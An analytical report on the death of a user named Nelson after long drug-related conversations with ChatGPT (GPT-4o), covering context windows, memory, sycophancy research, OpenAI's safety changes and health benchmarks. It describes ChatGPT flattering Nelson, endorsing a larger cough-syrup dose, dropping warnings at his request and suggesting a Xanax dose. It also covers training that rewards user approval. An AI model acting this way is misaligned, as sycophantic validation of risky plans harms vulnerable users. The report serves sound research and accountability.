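SFGATE reported that Nelson's "prompt history was 100% full" by the time he died and took this to mean that his earlier conversations heavily influenced ChatGPT's replies. The figure probably refers to the storage limit for saved notes, which ChatGPT displayed as a percentage. If so, ChatGPT had saved many notes, but the figure doesn't measure how much they affected any particular answer. ChatGPT also could not save new notes until the user deleted old ones, so if Nelson's storage was already full on 17 May, it had no room for a note about the overdose.

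ChatGPT saved the first known note on 3 June 2024, when OpenAI had opened the memory feature to Plus customers but not yet to free users in general. This is weak evidence that Nelson had a paid account. If he was paying then and still paying a year later, he had the larger context window, and ChatGPT may have been able to draw on his past chats.

### Whether the small window was a design defect

In their complaint, Nelson's parents call GPT-4o's context window "compressed" and list it as one of five dangerous design features. According to PPC Land's summary, they argue that earlier warnings and refusals dropped out of the context window, so each new reply built on a version of the conversation in which Nelson's drug use seemed normal.

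Two of the same law firms make this claim in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, a complaint on behalf of Winters, a pastor who survived blood clots in his lungs. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him fewer reminders to see a doctor the longer he used it. That resembles the change in Nelson's conversations, although lawyers selected the evidence in both cases.

The claim has some basis. OpenAI gave Enterprise customers a context window sixteen times as large as the one for free accounts, so it chose the smaller size. It probably did so to save money, since processing longer text takes more computing power. A larger window would have kept the emergency warning of 17 May available to ChatGPT for longer.

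But a larger window would also have kept more of the conversation about getting high, including Nelson's request not to hear about the dangers and ChatGPT's own tips, which could make another obliging answer more likely. In its August statement, OpenAI attributed the weakening of safeguards to conversations growing longer, which suggests that a larger window could make some answers worse.

ChatGPT's refusals in November 2023 and April 2024 came in separate conversations, so a larger context window would not have carried them into 2025 either. Only saved memory or the use of past chats could have done that.

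Two weeks after a friend reported a massive overdose, ChatGPT's published reply about Xanax showed no sign of taking it into account. This is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have had software record the emergency and make later answers about the same drug more cautious, whatever the size of the context window.

Replaying Nelson's messages to GPT-4o with context windows of different sizes could help settle the question. Outside researchers could still reach a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface in 2026, as Jamil and Schmitt did. But without OpenAI's records, they could not reproduce the hidden instructions, the filters or the notes about Nelson.

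Those records could also show which plan he had and what text the model received before each reply. They might show that a smaller model wrote some of the replies, because free accounts switched from GPT-4o to a smaller model after a certain number of messages.

### What OpenAI has changed

By late August 2025, ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult, long test conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had also begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

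Free users later got a larger context window, which an OpenAI help page lists as 16,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model. Plus users still had 32,000. In 2026 OpenAI also introduced a new memory system that lets users correct a summary of what ChatGPT knows about them and choose which topics it brings up. A user with a drug problem could presumably ask it not to mention the problem.

The change most relevant to Nelson came on 14 May 2026, two days after his parents sued. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to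 others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe replies remained.

A summary of this kind could have made the overdose report of 17 May available to ChatGPT in the conversation of 31 May. But OpenAI limited the feature to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and said it might add biology and cybersecurity. Nelson repeatedly told ChatGPT that he did not want to overdose, so his questions might not have triggered a summary even under the new system.

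## Sycophancy and emotional dependence

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or less safe. Nelson's parents blame his death on ChatGPT's sycophancy, its human-like expressions of feeling and its encouragement to keep writing. They argue that these features made him trust the drug advice and depend on the chatbot. The logs are strong evidence that ChatGPT validated his drug plans, but it is harder to establish that he was emotionally dependent on it, or that its design caused that dependence.

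### Affection and attachment in the logs

After ChatGPT answered a question about mixing Xanax and alcohol, Nelson wrote "ok thanks love you pookie". According to SFGATE, ChatGPT replied, "Love you too, stay safe out there, pookie!" with a blue heart. "Pookie" is a playful pet name, and Nelson may have been joking, so the exchange is weak evidence of dependence. ChatGPT copied his tone, which models often do because text in the same tone is a likely continuation of a conversation. But a friend who had just heard that question would probably have asked whether he was about to mix the two.

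When Nelson said during the cough syrup conversation that he would probably keep texting, ChatGPT replied, "I'm here for it, so keep texting away." Someone who has taken a lot of cough syrup is safer describing how he feels than staying silent, but ChatGPT could have suggested he text a friend.

The complaint also quotes ChatGPT promising to always be available. PPC Land lists "I'm here whenever you need to talk, no matter what" and "You're never alone", and dates the second to 3 September 2024. PPC Land does not report what Nelson had written before these messages. A crisis line volunteer might say much the same to a lonely caller, but could also send help.

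SFGATE reports that Nelson asked ChatGPT about maths, tattoos, religion, history and arguments with a friend. He also vented his frustrations to it and asked whether Zoloft, an antidepressant, could help him talk to his parents. His messages rose to about 1,400 a month by his parents' count, which does not separate homework questions from personal conversations.

After spending more than 40 hours reading her son's account, Turner-Scott told SFGATE that he "felt like ChatGPT was his best friend" and was withdrawing into it. However, she formed this view after his death, and Nelson does not call ChatGPT his best friend in any of the published messages. She also said he had great friends who loved him. One of them typed for him during the emergency of 17 May, and that month he told his mother about his drinking. He had not cut himself off from people, although he may have taken his most private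 questions to ChatGPT first.

### How training can reward agreement

During training, OpenAI scores each reply by combining several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. Data on what users like comes partly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

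People often like to hear that they are right, so training a model on their ratings can reward agreement even when it is unwise. In a hypothetical example, a blunt warning scores 0.9 for quality and 0.3 for user approval, while an agreeable answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval counts for a tenth of the total score, the warning wins by 0.84 to 0.63. Once approval counts for more than a third, the agreeable answer wins, and at half it leads by 0.75 to 0.60. Giving approval more weight can therefore make a model flatter people even if nobody intends it to.

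Ratings also come too early to capture some kinds of harm. A user who asks for help with a drug trip may approve of an enthusiastic answer right away, and is unlikely to change the rating if the trip goes badly.

### The update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

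The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-launch checks did not include a specific test for it. The company released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". On the night of 27 April it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

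Nelson died about a month later, so ChatGPT was no longer using the withdrawn update when it last replied to him. The update also did not produce any of the drug answers that reporters have dated, because none is dated between 3 February and 2 May 2025. An undated message, such as the one with "pookie", could come from those few days in April. Agreeable replies from that week could also have influenced later ones through an ongoing conversation or saved memory, but no published evidence shows that they did.

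PPC Land reports that the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged GPT-4o was "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's original statement used that phrase to describe an update it had just withdrawn, so the phrase is weak evidence about the version Nelson was using in May, which OpenAI described as more balanced.

The episode is better evidence of what OpenAI knew. On 2 May 2025, 29 days before Nelson died, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about emotional over-reliance and "risky behavior". It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it needed to treat this use with great care.

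### How ChatGPT validated Nelson's risks

Researchers first measured sycophancy mainly as agreement with false statements. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for a broader habit of affirming the user's actions, views and self-image. The term fits the cough syrup conversation well, since ChatGPT told Nelson "You're doing this right" and praised his "good harm reduction instincts" while endorsing a larger dose.

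In that reply, ChatGPT praised his judgment and treated his experience as a reason to expect that the next trip would be safe. It should have questioned the dose, because getting through one dose is little evidence that a larger one will be safe. A larger dose can cause symptoms that the first did not.

When Nelson asked ChatGPT about his blurred vision on 17 May, he told it to leave out the dangers because "I don't want to worry", and it reassured him. The toxicologist Craig Smolin told SFGATE he would have replied that he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers, and "that the person's worry is justified".

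The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT quickly reversed its position whenever Nelson showed even mild displeasure. The February exchange about Xanax and cannabis partly fits this allegation. ChatGPT gave in after he asked again, but he had also changed his description of the dose, so his displeasure alone does not explain the reversal.

Sycophancy explains the last reply less fully. Nelson had not expressed an opinion that ChatGPT could flatter, and ChatGPT did warn him. However, his question already contained a remedy, and ChatGPT built its advice around it. Some researchers count a failure to challenge the user's framing as sycophancy, and by that standard the reply was partly sycophantic. Alternatively, the model may have failed to apply its own warning to the dose it suggested.

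### Experiments on sycophantic replies

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 test questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these users wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

Another set of statements described harmful actions, including deception and self-harm. Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, the models endorsed it 47% of the time. The typical model gave a clear verdict on fewer than a quarter of the statements.

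The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

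Another experiment compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The tone did not significantly affect how strongly people felt they were in the right. This suggests that ChatGPT's approval of Nelson's plans was more harmful than its pet names, and that a chatbot could be friendly without endorsing everything a user proposes.

These experiments concerned disputes between people, and each participant had only one session. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They used sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, all built on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

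In their main experiment, 1,364 American adults either talked to one of the chatbots twelve times over three weeks or used none. The topics included unhealthy coping habits and other questionable choices. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, a gap 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They also reported a stronger intention to act on the chatbot's advice, which is the result most relevant to Nelson.

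Satisfaction with real social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary), which researchers normally call a small effect. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The experiment therefore supports Turner-Scott's fear that a chatbot can come to rival friends, but not her impression that it makes people withdraw from them, at least within three weeks.

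In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after a single sycophantic conversation, participants were more likely to feel they had already talked a problem through enough. Participants also expected that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort. Both effects were small. If Nelson reacted the same way, he may have felt less need to discuss his drug use with anyone else, but there is no way to tell from the published logs.

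### Studies of heavy use and emotional reliance

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies two months before Nelson died. In one of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

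People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. The association was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were linked to more dependence than freely chosen ones. Someone can therefore come to rely on a chatbot without mainly confiding in it, which fits the wide range of subjects Nelson discussed.

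But the participants chose how long to chat, so the study cannot show that longer use made them lonely. Fang and colleagues also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The participants were about 40 years old on average and used the chatbot for about five minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Nelson had conversations that lasted nearly ten hours, far outside the range of the study.

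The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to look for emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. It found that most people rarely or never used ChatGPT in an emotional way, but a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. The study could not separate the model's influence from that of events in people's lives. It also concentrated on heavy users of the voice feature, whereas the published excerpts of Nelson's conversations are all text.

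In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who used them more tended to feel more isolated afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still tended to use chatbots more later, but those who used them more did not tend to feel less connected afterwards. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) notes that all the answers were self-reported and that fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

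*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 users surveyed answered again about a year later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), however, reports a small randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

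Together, these studies suggest that an average user faces little risk of dependence in the first few weeks. They give much less information about someone like Nelson, who was taking drugs and used ChatGPT for two years, often for hours at a time.

### Whether distress and drug use drove his heavy use

Nelson's heavy use of ChatGPT may have been a result of his problems rather than a cause of them. SFGATE found that he was anxious and depressed and was using drugs heavily to self-medicate. People who use drugs also have questions about doses, nausea, tolerance and what to do when something feels wrong. Someone who is frightened or awake at 3 am may send dozens of messages to a chatbot because it is available.

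The dates partly support this explanation. He began asking about drugs before GPT-4o existed, and ChatGPT saved its note about his substance abuse only three weeks after the model came out, which is very little time for it to have caused the problem. PPC Land also says the monthly message count rose steadily from early 2023, so at least some of the increase came before GPT-4o.

Apart from Nelson's distress, ChatGPT's willingness to answer probably increased his use of it for drug advice, whatever first led him to ask. When it refused to answer in November 2023, he closed the tab within seconds. He would probably not have spent ten hours discussing cough syrup with a chatbot that kept refusing, though he might have taken the same questions to Reddit.

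The most likely explanation is that Nelson's distress and drug use came first and that ChatGPT's agreeable answers then gave him reasons to return. Folk and Dunn found some evidence of a similar cycle with loneliness, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions. A monthly count of Nelson's messages by subject would be a better test. If his drug questions increased well before his other messages, drug use probably drove much of the growth. If messages on all subjects increased together after GPT-4o's release, the parents' explanation would be more convincing.

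### Whether OpenAI built ChatGPT to maximise engagement

The parents allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to prolong conversations and increase the number of messages. SFGATE similarly claims that the chatbot's "ultimate goal" was to keep its user satisfied and engaged. ChatGPT's offer on Nelson's last night to "troubleshoot further" and its invitation to "keep texting away" fit the allegation, although a helpful assistant without that goal might also offer to continue.

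OpenAI has acknowledged that it looks at usage patterns, among other measures, when it tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small group of users, so usage could have affected which version it released. That does not show that OpenAI trained the model to make conversations longer, and the reward signals the company listed do not include time or message counts. Internal documents about the user tests would be the best evidence.

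The commercial incentive is also more complicated than the parents suggest. Long conversations use computing power that OpenAI has to pay for, and a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages as for a thousand. But a subscriber who likes ChatGPT is less likely to cancel. PPC Land connects the lawsuit to OpenAI's advertising business, which profits from the time people spend using ChatGPT, though OpenAI only opened its self-serve advertising system to American businesses in May 2026, a year after Nelson died.

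Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, so training for approval may also increase use, even if the company doesn't intend it to. Some researchers go further and say that companion chatbots are meant to prolong use. One of them says in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* that these chatbots "are designed to promote engagement". That claim may not apply to ChatGPT, which is a general assistant.

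### The retirement of GPT-4o and its successors

User protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025, and some of those users had grown attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some paying subscribers told OpenAI they preferred its conversational style and warmth.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had improved personalities. It did not give safety as a reason, although SFGATE had published Nelson's story three weeks earlier. The percentage was low partly because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. About 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

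GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, about 64% lower than the most recent GPT-4o, which scored 0.145. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary that quotes these results, also gives early measurements from real conversations, in which sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests came after the April rollback, so withdrawing the update had not reduced sycophancy to GPT-5's level. The tests covered sycophancy in general, and a low average score does not guarantee a good answer about drugs.

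The same commentary warns that training against obvious flattery could teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice. A user would probably recognise "Hell yes" as enthusiasm, but might think a calm list of reasons supporting a plan was an independent opinion. GPT-4o gave Nelson both kinds of reply.

OpenAI later added a test of emotional reliance to its standard safety checks, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. It has also given users more control over ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, partly in response to users who missed GPT-4o. Such settings may not protect the users who most need disagreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, but more likely to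 feel that it understood them.

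## How chatbots perform when tested on drug and emergency questions

Nelson's chats cover only one person, so they cannot show how often ChatGPT gave dangerous health advice. OpenAI and outside researchers have tried to measure this by asking chatbots fixed sets of questions. GPT-4o made many errors on urgent health questions, and newer models make far fewer, but none of the tests closely resembles Nelson's conversations.

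### HealthBench and GPT-4o's scores

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions, in May 2025, the month Nelson died. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and a model has to answer the last message in each. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, who wrote a separate checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total. A reply gains up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, but loses points if that criterion describes something harmful. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marks the replies.

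A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a user who has taken an opioid asks whether a sedative would help with nausea. A doctor might award 10 points for warning that the combination can stop breathing, 8 for explaining when to call an ambulance and 7 for asking what else the user has taken, and subtract 9 for suggesting a dose. A reply that only gives the warning scores 10 out of a possible 25, or 40%. If it also suggests a dose, it scores 1 out of 25, or 4%. A reply that only suggests a dose scores minus 36%. HealthBench reports a model's average across all conversations as zero if it is negative.

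SFGATE reported that the model Nelson was using scored 0% on "hard" conversations and 32% on "realistic" ones. Both figures match a chart from OpenAI. The 32% is the score for the whole test, and the 0% is for a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, as The Decoder explains. The scoring adds points for good advice and subtracts penalties, so neither figure is the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly. A zero can mean that the penalties cancelled out the points, even if some answers were useful.

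In the same chart, GPT-4o scored 88.7% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. GPT-4o therefore usually did what doctors agreed was most important, but left out much of what a thorough answer would include.

Another OpenAI chart gives error rates for urgent situations, which makes it more relevant to Nelson. GPT-4o's rate was 20.6%, compared with 1.8% for its successor, the standard GPT-5 model, and 0.4% for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. OpenAI had an interest in GPT-5 doing well, and it designed and ran the test and used its own model to mark the answers. Still, lenient marking is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Nelson's last question looked less urgent than a typical emergency, so GPT-4o's error rate on questions like his may have been higher than 20.6%.

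### Scores of newer models

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant available to free users in May 2026 and says it performs about as well on health questions as the company's strongest models at the time. OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers for comparison. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the model's answers scored higher than those of both GPT-4o and the physicians in all five categories, and that the rate of incorrect health statements had fallen by 71% in two months.

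HealthBench Hard has remained difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more powerful model from the summer of 2026, scored 31.1, or 33.1 when adjusted for answer length, according to the model comparison site LLM Reference. OpenAI's o3 scored 31.6 in 2025. The unadjusted scores may understate the progress since then, because a long answer can meet more criteria than an equally safe short one. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinical work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. This score is not comparable with those Anthropic reports for its own models, according to LLM Reference.

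OpenAI has also set up the test incorrectly. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on a model released in September, the company revised the HealthBench scores because of this error.

### The triage study of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service within ChatGPT, in January 2026. Nelson's parents want a court to suspend it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the service judged the urgency of a medical problem. They ran the test from 9 to 11 January, within days of the launch.

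To test ChatGPT Health, clinicians wrote 60 cases covering 21 medical specialties. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The cases were 30 situations in two versions, one with measurements such as blood test results and one with only symptoms and medical history. The researchers also varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This made 16 variations of each case and 960 responses in all. For each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters in a new conversation, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now).

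ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%). In 65% of responses to the least urgent cases, it told people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses. One was a serious asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers also tested four unmistakable emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 responses. The study is therefore good evidence that the service could miss an emergency that was still developing, but not that it missed half of all emergencies.

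ChatGPT had responded similarly to Nelson, recognising the overdose his friend reported on 17 May but not the danger in his question of 31 May. But none of the study's cases was a drug overdose, and ChatGPT Health was not using GPT-4o.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health often identified the danger in its explanation and then reassured the patient. In one version of the asthma case, the patient had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, signs that breathing is failing. ChatGPT Health still recommended waiting in 13 of 16 responses, often because the patient could speak in full sentences. ChatGPT's last known reply to Nelson similarly included a warning but still suggested a dose.

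ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of borderline responses when a friend or relative in the test scenario played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Playing down the symptoms made no significant difference in clear-cut urgent cases. Nelson's question about "small amounts" of Xanax also made the risk sound minor, although he was describing his own plan, not someone else's opinion.

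Irrelevant details could also stop ChatGPT Health from showing the crisis line banner it is supposed to display to people at risk of suicide. In one case, where a patient had identified a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none after the researchers added test results and vital signs. Only four of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts ever triggered the banner, according to Healthcare Brew (2026).

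### OpenAI's objection and a re-test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Unlike ordinary users, the researchers had told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this objection on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the same 60 cases, without the variations in race, gender and circumstances. They also rewrote the cases in words a patient might use, and a doctor checked that the rewriting had not changed the facts or the urgency. The models answered each version either with a letter or in prose. Two language models assigned each prose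 answer to one of the four levels. Under-triage in the emergencies varied widely.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 50% |

The 50% error rate is less alarming than it looks because in every error the model still recommended seeing a doctor soon, usually the same day, instead of going straight to the emergency room. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically said to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The original scale has no level for this kind of advice. A doctor who reviewed 23 of the prose answers considered 20 safe.

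Fraile Navarro and colleagues also doubted that the asthma patient had to go straight to the emergency room, because the doctor who reviewed the answers disagreed with that standard. Their doubt is reasonable for the version of the case without measurements, but weaker for the version in which the patient has low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. All six models sent that patient to the emergency room every time when they received the original wording and had to choose a letter. The re-test did not include ChatGPT Health, so it does not show that the service was safe. ChatGPT Health had got one of the four emergency cases wrong in their basic form, but four responses are too few to give a reliable error rate.

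About 60% of the prose answers in the re-test depended on information the model did not have, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. A test that ends after one reply cannot measure whether the patient would answer the question or follow the conditional advice.

ChatGPT's last known reply to Nelson also contained a condition, about alcohol, but he could take the suggested Xanax without checking it. A diabetic patient who followed the models' advice and could not check the condition would go to hospital. Advice that depends on missing information is much safer if users who can't supply that information get more help.

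### Tests with real people

A chatbot's medical knowledge is of limited use if people leave out information it needs. In a British trial, 1,298 adults read medical scenarios and had to decide what was wrong and what to do. Some could use one of three language models, including GPT-4o, while others used any source they liked, usually a search engine. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the models identified 95% of the conditions when researchers typed in the full scenario, but 34% in conversations with participants. The correct course of action followed 56% of the time when researchers entered the scenario and 44% of the time when participants used the chatbot, which was no better than the group without one.

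Participants often left out important facts, and small changes in wording could produce very different advice. This is strong evidence that a high score on complete, well-written cases overestimates how much a chatbot will help an ordinary user. The participants were sober and had no personal stake in the answer. Nelson felt sick and was under the influence of kratom, so he may have been even more likely to leave out important facts.

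In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test of medical chatbots is how well they tell real people how urgently to seek care, and that human clinicians are still better at this. For the Washington Post article *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, Fowler selected a dozen real health conversations from a collection of 47,000 ChatGPT chats and asked a doctor to score them. The scores varied widely, but a dozen conversations picked by a journalist cannot show how common very good or very bad answers are.

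### Accounts posing as teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that investigates online harm, published *Fake friend*, a report on its test of ChatGPT, in August 2025, two months after Nelson died. The group's researchers opened accounts as three invented 13-year-olds. One asked about self-harm, another about eating disorders and the third about alcohol and drugs. Each conversation lasted up to two hours and followed a list of 20 prompts.

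The group then repeated the 60 prompts and collected 1,200 responses, an average of 20 per prompt. Vilcarino (2025) reported in Education Week that more than half were harmful by the group's standards. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. In their account, which PBS carried, ChatGPT usually warned the supposed teenagers about the danger and then gave them detailed, personalised plans, including plans for drug use. OpenAI responded that it was still working to improve how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations.

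This is the closest of the large tests to Nelson's case in timing and subject, because GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's main model when the group did its research. It suggests that ChatGPT commonly gave warnings followed by practical help, as in Nelson's account. But the group wrote the prompts to find failures and judged the answers itself, so its figure does not estimate how often ordinary teenagers received harmful advice. The combined result also gives no separate rate for drugs. Nelson was an adult, and some answers that are clearly wrong for a 13-year-old are debatable for an adult.

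### Tests of harm-reduction answers

The campaign group counted a detailed answer about taking drugs as a failure. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models give accurate information to people who use drugs, and counts a refusal as a failure to help. The same model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other, depending on whether its makers think a chatbot should answer such questions.

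HRIPBench contains 2,160 questions with reference answers from four harm-reduction sources. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to turn most of the source material into questions. They took the questions about combining drugs from a chart by TripSit, an online harm-reduction group. Software compared the reference answers with those of 11 models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 but not GPT-4o.

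Most of the questions were yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. GPT-4o-mini answered 88.4% of these correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 88.0%. GPT-4.1 mostly erred on the side of caution. It missed 22% of the cases where the correct answer was yes, but only 3.6% of its yes answers were wrong. When the researchers let the models consult the harm-reduction sources, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 93.0% and the best model reached 95.3%.

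The models did much worse on amounts and timings, with accuracy often below 60% even when the researchers accepted answers that were somewhat off. A wrong estimate of how long withdrawal lasts is less dangerous than a wrong dose. The reference answers also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues criticised o3-mini for suggesting too much ketamine, but their source gave only a minimum dose for the effect in question, so the model's figure did not contradict it. A dose that matches the source also isn't necessarily safe, because the right amount depends on the person.

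When asked to choose a risk level for drug combinations, the models usually overestimated the danger. But o4-mini rated opioids with ketamine as low risk under medical supervision, while the chart lists the combination as dangerous because someone who passes out may choke on vomit. With access to the sources, the models no longer made such severe underestimates, but they slightly underestimated the risk in more cases.

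All 150 combination questions used the same wording, "Is it safe to mix" one drug and another. Nelson's last known question, whether Xanax could relieve nausea from kratom, was harder. To answer it well, a model had to recognise that he was asking about a combination and that kratom acts partly like an opioid. A model could give the correct risk level for mixing opioids and benzodiazepines and still miss the danger in his question.

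In *Evaluating generative AI responses to real-world drug-related questions*, Giorgi, Isman and colleagues (2024) put questions from online recovery forums to ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 and asked addiction clinicians to rate the answers. The clinicians rated them highly overall, but some contained dangerous errors, such as approving of detox at home or giving the wrong emergency helpline. Rewording a question could also change the advice. These models are now several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but the study still shows why users might not notice a mistake. Dr Curtis, interviewed in Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, said that answers can seem compassionate and clinically informed while containing critical errors, and that people trust them more because they seem credible.

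### What short tests miss

Most of these tests measure a single reply to a user the model knows nothing about. The triage researchers opened a new conversation for every case. HealthBench includes some longer conversations, but their earlier replies are already written, so it doesn't test how a model continues after giving bad advice of its own. Nelson's longest conversations contained hours of ChatGPT's own replies. In Jamil and Schmitt's experiment, unsafe guidance became much more common after the first reply, which suggests that a good first answer can make a model seem safer than it is. The tests also leave out saved memory.

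The invented users are also usually neutral, whereas Nelson told the chatbot he loved it, asked it to leave out the dangers and invited it to join in planning a drug trip.

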